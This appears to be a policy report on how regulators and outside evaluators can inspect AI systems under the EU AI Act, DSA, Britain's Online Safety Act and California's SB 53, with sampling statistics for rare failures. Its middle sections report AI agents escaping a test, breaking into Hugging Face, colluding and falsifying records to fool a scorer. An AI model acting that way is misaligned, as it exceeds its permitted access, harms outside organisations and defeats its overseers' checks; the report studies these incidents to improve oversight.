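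Authorities can do more than examine documents and data. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* also lets them acquire samples of a product, even under a cover identity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists inspecting and reverse-engineering samples among the powers that apply to AI, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows authorities to use this power remotely. An authority could therefore subscribe to a hiring tool as if it were a small business and submit a thousand invented applications. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counts "evaluating systems" among the authorities' powers. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests if they can't settle a question from the documents.

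However, a subscription gives the authority only the version that the vendor sells. An employer may have changed the pass mark or connected the tool to its own records, and the authority cannot buy that modified version. To test it, the authority would have to visit the employer and rely on its power to inspect and check products. That power suits physical products, which an inspector can take away and test. It is unclear from the text whether an inspector may also type questions into a company's running system, or make the company do so.

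So the gap that Rawal and colleagues describe is real but narrower than they suggest. It matters most for systems that one business has adapted for its own use, and these systems' technical files are also the least likely to describe what is running.

### What Article 75a adds

In 2026, lawmakers gave the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu) lets the office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also inspect remotely or on site, appoint outside experts, and order companies to keep data and documents. It can use the powers of a market surveillance authority before it opens an investigation.

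During a visit, officials may examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check whether the planned force is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office's decision is legal.

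An order for "access to" a system is the clearest basis in the Act for examining one in operation, but the article doesn't define access. A company might offer a supervised demonstration, while the AI Office might want an account from which it can send thousands of questions. The wording is broad enough to cover such an account, and a demonstration that the company controlled would defeat much of the purpose of access.

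The order to retain data could matter just as much, because much evidence of what an AI system did disappears quickly. If French investigators had been able to give such an order early enough, it could have stopped BriefCam's old logs from expiring after a year, but it couldn't have added information that the logs never recorded.

Article 75a doesn't cover most businesses' own systems, because the AI Office supervises only two groups. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the first is systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Some systems are exempt, including some provided by police forces and financial institutions. ChatGPT belongs to the first group. The lender's agent doesn't, because the lender or its vendor built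 it on another company's model. A national authority would have to inspect the agent with the older powers, so the gap remains in that case.

If the national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The system may change before then. Grok's retired instructions were live for only 16 hours, and a company may replace its model within four months.

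### When the system runs outside the EU

The AI Office's officials may enter only premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both have offices in Dublin. Officials visiting those offices could examine relevant data regardless of the medium it is stored on. If an employee in Dublin can open the production logs, it may matter little where the server is. But officials may find only contracts and e-mails if the office's staff are salespeople and lawyers whose accounts can't reach the logs.

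Article 75a puts no such geographical limit on orders for access. A company in California can comply with an order by opening an account for the AI Office. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its product in the EU, but can't send anyone to collect the evidence. The threat of these penalties should persuade a company that wants European customers. But imposing them takes time, and a company that receives an order abroad can prepare in ways it couldn't if officials were already on site.

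The location of the model's servers would hardly matter for the lender, because the hardship team, the settings page and the manager who changed the prompt would all be in the lender's own office. An AI company's internal agents are harder to inspect, since the agents, their logs and the people who supervise them may all be on another continent.

### Evaluating a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test general-purpose models directly if the information it has already requested is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

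The second ground applies in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and can choose evaluators from among them.

Article 92 mentions access through an API, source code and other technical means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It took effect on August 10, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. Its access can match or exceed an employee's. It can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't meet a request for large-scale testing with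 a connection too slow to run the tests.

The Commission may also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the company to read the test questions and then train its next model to answer them, or put special safeguards around the subjects that interested the Commission. Without logs, the company also cannot check the Commission's account of an exchange, so the evaluators will need good records of their own in case a finding ends up in court.

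This is deeper access than most outside evaluators have had, and the company is legally required to provide it. But the evaluators still choose the questions, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The regulation's list doesn't mention customers' conversations. Employee-level access might include them if the company's own staff can read them, but a company could object that Article 92 grants access to a model and that users' chats aren't part of one. To find the sort of harm that Sharma and colleagues measured in real conversations with Claude, the AI Office might do better to ask for the figures in a formal request for information or use its powers over AI systems.

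### The first requests

In the spring, the Commission had to negotiate for access to an AI model without the power to require it. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on May 28 that officials would soon visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. Anthropic agreed in June, after months of EU requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

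The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Blocking an evaluation is punishable in itself, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin. Models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm adds that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company and to use its formal powers if those fail.

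The principal duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Before the 2027 date, an authority that demands a hiring tool's technical file may find that none exists, because the provider isn't yet required to write one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that such providers received requests titled "Simple request for information". In his view, the requests show that the office expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the required documentation and appointed a representative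 in the EU. He thinks it also expects them to have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or found another way to comply with its contents. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies ran models in environments that the models couldn't break out of.

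In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by July 31. In September, the Commission received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

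OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews reported on October 14 in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, which would make them a second round after those of August. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

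On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc repeats this account. A Commission spokesperson, however, said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

By early December, the Commission had used its new powers in these two cases to ask for paperwork. That is a sensible start, because the companies know what their agents did and the Commission doesn't. But written answers can't show whether a company searched all its logs. Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first search. The AI Office could ask how each company searched and which records it left out, then use Article 92 or 75a if the answers were poor.

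### Does the law reach an escape from a test?

The larger obstacle may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises an argument, reported by Euronews, from Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. He said that the exemption clearly covers testing, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as having entered service because it had escaped.

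An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't police testing itself. The official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these companies believed, or at least intended, that their models were contained. Article 55 supports the Commission better, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory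 would be easier to apply to a model already on the market than to one the company had never released.

The answer will decide how much the AI Office can inspect. If Scannell is right, an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal could do serious damage in Europe without giving the office any right under this Act to see the agent's logs. Even if the Commission is right, the office's rights may begin only after the agent has escaped. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel has told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. A power to inspect only after an incident is of little use if nobody discloses the incident.

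### Denmark's first supervision

National authorities have also begun to enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, which took effect before most of its other rules. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (September 2026) that it had finished its first supervision of banned practices, which covered sectors including telemarketing.

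Call centres show why such supervision may need more than documents. The Act forbids employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this ban covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger, but not one that tracks its customers' anger. A recorded call contains both voices, so the same software could be legal or illegal depending on which voice it analyses and what the manager sees.

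A contract might show that the call centre had bought emotion analysis. An inspector could learn whose emotions the software analysed by asking for an export of the settings or having a supervisor open the dashboard during a video call. Sitting in the call centre for a day would add little unless the inspector suspected that managers were using the results in ways they hadn't admitted.

The Danish announcement describes the agency's work as a *tilsyn*, a term Danish authorities use for anything from a written questionnaire to a visit. A completed *tilsyn* is therefore evidence that the agency asked questions, but not that its staff watched any software running.

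### Ofcom can watch a test as it happens

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is much more explicit about live inspection. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act's rules on illegal content and the protection of children. Section 100 lets Ofcom require a service to demonstrate remotely, in real time, how its systems, features and algorithms operate. Ofcom can also specify a test or demonstration and view the information produced as it runs.

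Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether a video app recommends material about self-harm to children. It could have the company create an account for a fictional 13-year-old, watch certain videos and show Ofcom what the app suggests next. It could then ask the company to repeat the test with a different age. Rawal and colleagues find that Article 74 lacks this ability to obtain new outputs from chosen inputs. Ofcom views the test remotely, so it matters little whether the engineers are in London or California.

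When Ofcom uses this power, the company's staff operate the system while Ofcom watches, so Ofcom has to trust that they are showing it the version the public uses. Ofcom must also give at least seven days' notice, which gives the company time to correct a setting before the test. A test with one fictional child can't show how many real children saw the same material. To find that out, Ofcom can demand records under its ordinary information powers and compare them with what it watched. It can also send officers to a company's premises to observe the service in operation, normally after giving notice.

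The Act covers services where users can encounter one another's content, as well as search engines and pornography sites, so many chatbots fall outside it. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Ofcom said at the time that it couldn't investigate the separate Grok app for creating such images, because of the way the Act treated chatbots. It could therefore inspect the model's use on X, but not the same model's use in the app.

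### Algorithms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect such a company's premises and require it to provide access to its IT systems, algorithms and data handling, and to explain them. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms without a visit, require the company to preserve documents, and appoint outside experts. Neither article mentions real-time observation, so the DSA is less specific than the British law about how officials may watch a system work. However, it gives them clearer authority than Article 74 of the AI Act to examine more than a system's documentation.

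Article 75a is worded much like Article 72, but with "AI systems" in place of "databases and algorithms". The Commission's experience with the DSA is therefore a fair guide to how it may use the newer power. In January 2025, while investigating X, the Commission asked for internal documents about X's recommendation system and recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial APIs so its staff could study how the platform moderated posts and how accounts went viral.

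The three measures complement one another. The documents could show what X meant the recommender to do, while the APIs gave officials evidence of what was happening on the platform. The retention order protected the record of the recommender's history, since engineers can change the system at any time.

An AI system built into a very large platform can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), in which case the Commission enforces both. But the Commission can't freely combine what it learns under the two laws, because Article 75a lets it use information collected under the AI Act only for that Act's purposes. If evidence about a chatbot's design also suggested a breach of the DSA, the Commission might have to request it again under the DSA.

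### California relies on publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The EU's research exemption may leave such internal models outside EU rules, even though a model can be dangerous without ever being sold.

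Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who disclose certain dangers, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't give officials the right to enter a developer's offices, query a model or observe one in operation. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under California's general law without first suspecting a breach, but SB 53 doesn't require regular checks. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state has no routine way to compare these statements with the system, so it depends on employees, outside researchers and the developers themselves to expose false ones.

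Its definition of an incident is also narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way.

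Even if an incident qualified, the 15 days would start only when the developer discovered it. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in almost eight weeks after it happened. A developer that seldom searches its logs could therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet California's deadline, and the state has no inspectors to search the logs sooner.

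## What have outside investigators learned inside AI companies?

A few outside researchers have searched AI companies' logs, but they had access only because the companies invited them. No official has yet done so under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The most detailed case concerns agents that OpenAI was testing internally, not a product that customers were using. These visits are still the best public evidence of what an inspector might learn on an AI company's premises.

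### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

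The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, asked whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the evidence it supplied dated from July 7 or later.

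The original plan was for a two-day visit. After the investigators wrote up their results and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

The data improved between visits. At first the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents took no part in it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main "message board", an improvised channel the agents used to contact one another. That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the models' raw reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

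They then checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. An inspector at the lender could similarly pick 100 rescheduled loans from the accounts and look for the conversation behind each.

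The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators, who took no payment, gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. Another described a deceptive act so mildly that its account was misleading.

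The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack they were investigating. They saw no sign that it had deceived them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### What the transcripts revealed

Wijk and colleagues matched messages to transcripts and estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined soon after the attack began. Hugging Face could see the intrusion into its own systems, but it couldn't have learned from its records how many agents knew of the plan and declined.

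Investigators also learned more about the motive from the transcripts. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be solved in the intended way. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because taking out the impossible tasks might have removed the motive, while hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have.

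The instructions were clear that only one approach counted as a solution, so a reviewer reading the documentation would have found little wrong with them. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

At least 96 transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, all in small and obvious trials. Whenever the investigators found an agent's reasons for tampering, its stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not a person. This is only partly reassuring, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Anthropic acknowledged after its own incidents. The stated reasons are more believable here because the agents' messages to one another were largely about the same aim.

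The investigators could probably have done most of this work off-site if OpenAI had been willing to send out the transcripts. AI companies guard raw reasoning as a trade secret, so the investigators largely had to work on the premises to see it. The return visits were useful in themselves, though. The investigators had thought that a name recurring in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent.

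### What only OpenAI could see

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report is shorter, at 37 pages to the investigators' 91 (Fortune, 2026), but it covers several matters the investigators had agreed to leave out.

The most important issue is how OpenAI responded to early warnings. OpenAI writes that agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, and that around May 26 an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the same cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, added restrictions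 and resumed testing on July 7.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

A regulator would probably learn more from this history than from the agents' reasoning. It shows that OpenAI had alarms and people investigated them, but the tests continued, which is worse in one way than Knight Capital's unread error messages. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood team didn't see the report before publication, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security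 breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs.

The agreement also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR had said in July that a fuller investigation would need, among other things, to search the training data for similar incidents, and that METR thought it would help to remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

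### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations to be published. It also cut some background on how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators could say which cuts they thought were important, and they reported none beyond these two. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

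One critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have control over the final text and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Otherwise, the critic argued, legislators should consider requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

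Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They call the access "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running and supplied more data when they asked.

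I find the investigators persuasive about what the agents did, because they tested whether their evidence was complete and said where it was weak. The critic has the better case on scope, because nearly all of the seven questions were about the agents, and OpenAI's own decisions in June and early July were off limits. The AI Office, which has sent OpenAI formal requests for information, isn't limited to those questions.

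The terms had at least improved since June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval of its text from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing.

### Assessors who stay longer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

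OpenAI employees had seen warnings and let the tests continue. An embedded assessor might have recognised the danger sooner, but someone at the company would still have had to listen. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedding assessors may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions.

Amodei asked the assessors to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them.

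A company with the right to redact can still withhold much of what investigators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment of what that evidence meant. METR itself found much of the redacted material open to several interpretations.

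**OpenAI.** In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Under the common rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In the principles it issued in September, the company had asked for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

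The individual terms differ, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows by quoting them side by side.

| Assessor and host | Who sets the scope | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which has promised broad access | Anthropic | METR, with no veto by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Both, by agreeing on four claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research, in two reports |
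| METR at OpenAI | Both agree on one large training run, and METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI | Transluce, except for results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Both, by agreeing to monitor and debug training | OpenAI | Goodfire, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since an internal-only model drove the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

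Others think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

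The rules on conversations could matter most in an investigation like the one in August. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve the company before continuing the conversation. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. If someone on call on June 27 had wanted to stop the test and a manager had overruled them, Apollo Research might have heard about it but been able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

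Even limited access can expose weaknesses in a company's controls. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Wider access wouldn't make assessors independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but even resident bank examiners, who have legal authority, face accusations of regulatory capture.

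Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an outside audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Because these terms vary so much, a regulator can learn very little from the label "independently assessed". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an advanced AI developer can justify. Higher levels require the auditor to see more and rely less on the company's word.

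| Level | What the auditor has to see | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with much of the information coming from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
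| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and the subject, the evidence may include a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. For especially sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on the premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The August investigation shows that an AI summary can leave out what an auditor needs. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, and their organisations would get more work if companies adopted it.

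The August investigation falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The investigators saw more of the agents' raw reasoning than most outside evaluators do, which goes beyond an ordinary AAL-1 audit. But AAL-2 also requires examining the company as a whole, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and decisions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems closer to AAL-2 because it covers the company's safety commitments.

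None of these arrangements comes near AAL-4. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. To rule out deception, the investigators would have needed a second record that OpenAI couldn't alter, such as logs that an outside body stored while the agents ran.

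## How much must an inspector see, and what can mislead an inspection?

The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left most of the reading to AI agents. An inspector at the lender would have shorter conversations to review, but many more of them, and would need to know how many to check before finding no problems was good evidence that problems were rare.

### How many cases are enough?

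Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its replies and that the inspector picks n replies at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, so the chance that all of them are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05, which means that n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

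n ≈ 3 / p.

By the same rule, an inspector who reads 300 random replies without finding a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%.

OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Both are realistic values of p. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an inspector would need to read about 8,500 replies at the real rate, or about 176,000 at the forecast rate. At two minutes per reply, a person can read about 200 in a day, so the inspection would take two months at the real rate and four years at the forecast rate.

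Inspectors need even more data to notice a kind of failure that nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the rule above, this result would exclude any new kind more common than 0.4 per 100,000 conversations. They claimed to have excluded only those more common than 2.9 per 100,000, because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

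The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they cluster. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though edits to the system prompt may explain some of this. So 8,500 replies from a single day are a weaker sample than 8,500 spread over three months.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a shortcut for laboratory tests, which is to make a rare failure more common in a controlled way, measure its rate under those conditions, and extrapolate back to the normal rate. One such estimate came within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts, which take a few hundred thousand trials, but the paper attributes part of that success to luck.

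### Letting software read first

Suppose that the inspector has a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. In 100,000 replies at the higher rate, it would flag 35.2 × 0.9 ≈ 32 real failures and about 100 good replies. The share of flagged replies that are real failures is

32 / (32 + 100) ≈ 24%.

| | 35.2 failures per 100,000 | 1.7 failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
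| Replies to read for a 95% chance of one failure, without a detector | 8,500 | 176,000 |
| Share of flagged replies that are real failures | 24% | 1.5% |
| Replies the detector must scan for a 95% chance of catching one | 9,500 | 196,000 |
| Flagged replies a person must then read | 12 | 200 |

This detector is an excellent filter because it cuts four years of reading to a day, but it is poor for counting failures. A company that reported every flag as a failure would overstate the higher rate almost fourfold.

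Pinterest has the same difficulty with posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that when one view in 1,000 involves a violation, a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes about half of all detections false. Their system takes a daily random sample from the record of what users saw. It picks risky and widely seen posts more often, then gives each less weight in the total to compensate. People check some of the labels to estimate the detector's errors, and a standard formula can then correct the result:

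true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

With the figures above, the formula recovers the true 35 per 100,000. But if the false-alarm rate were really 0.12% and the inspector believed it was 0.1%, the estimate would be about 22 per 100,000 too high. For very rare failures, having a person read every flagged reply is safer.

The formula is more useful for checking a limit on common failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a detector's error rates on a small set of human-labelled cases, then adjusts the pass threshold to account for those rates. If a rule permitted failures in 1% of replies, and the detector had 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, it would flag 2.9% of replies from a system exactly at the limit.

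Actual sensitivity may be lower than 90%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated customers to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Many defects involved several messages, such as when the agent lost track of the cart or ignored a customer's "confirm".

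In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model doing the checking wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. An inspector should ask what happens after a detector raises a concern, and should test the detector on known failures before trusting it when it reports no problems. Collecting those failures takes experts time, and a detector that catches known kinds of failure may still miss new ones.

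### What one day can establish

A day is enough to find a common failure. If the lender's agent fails to refer 30% of customers in difficulty, an inspector who reads ten conversations with customers in difficulty has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. A day is also enough to check facts that aren't rates, such as the current threshold or who can edit the prompt.

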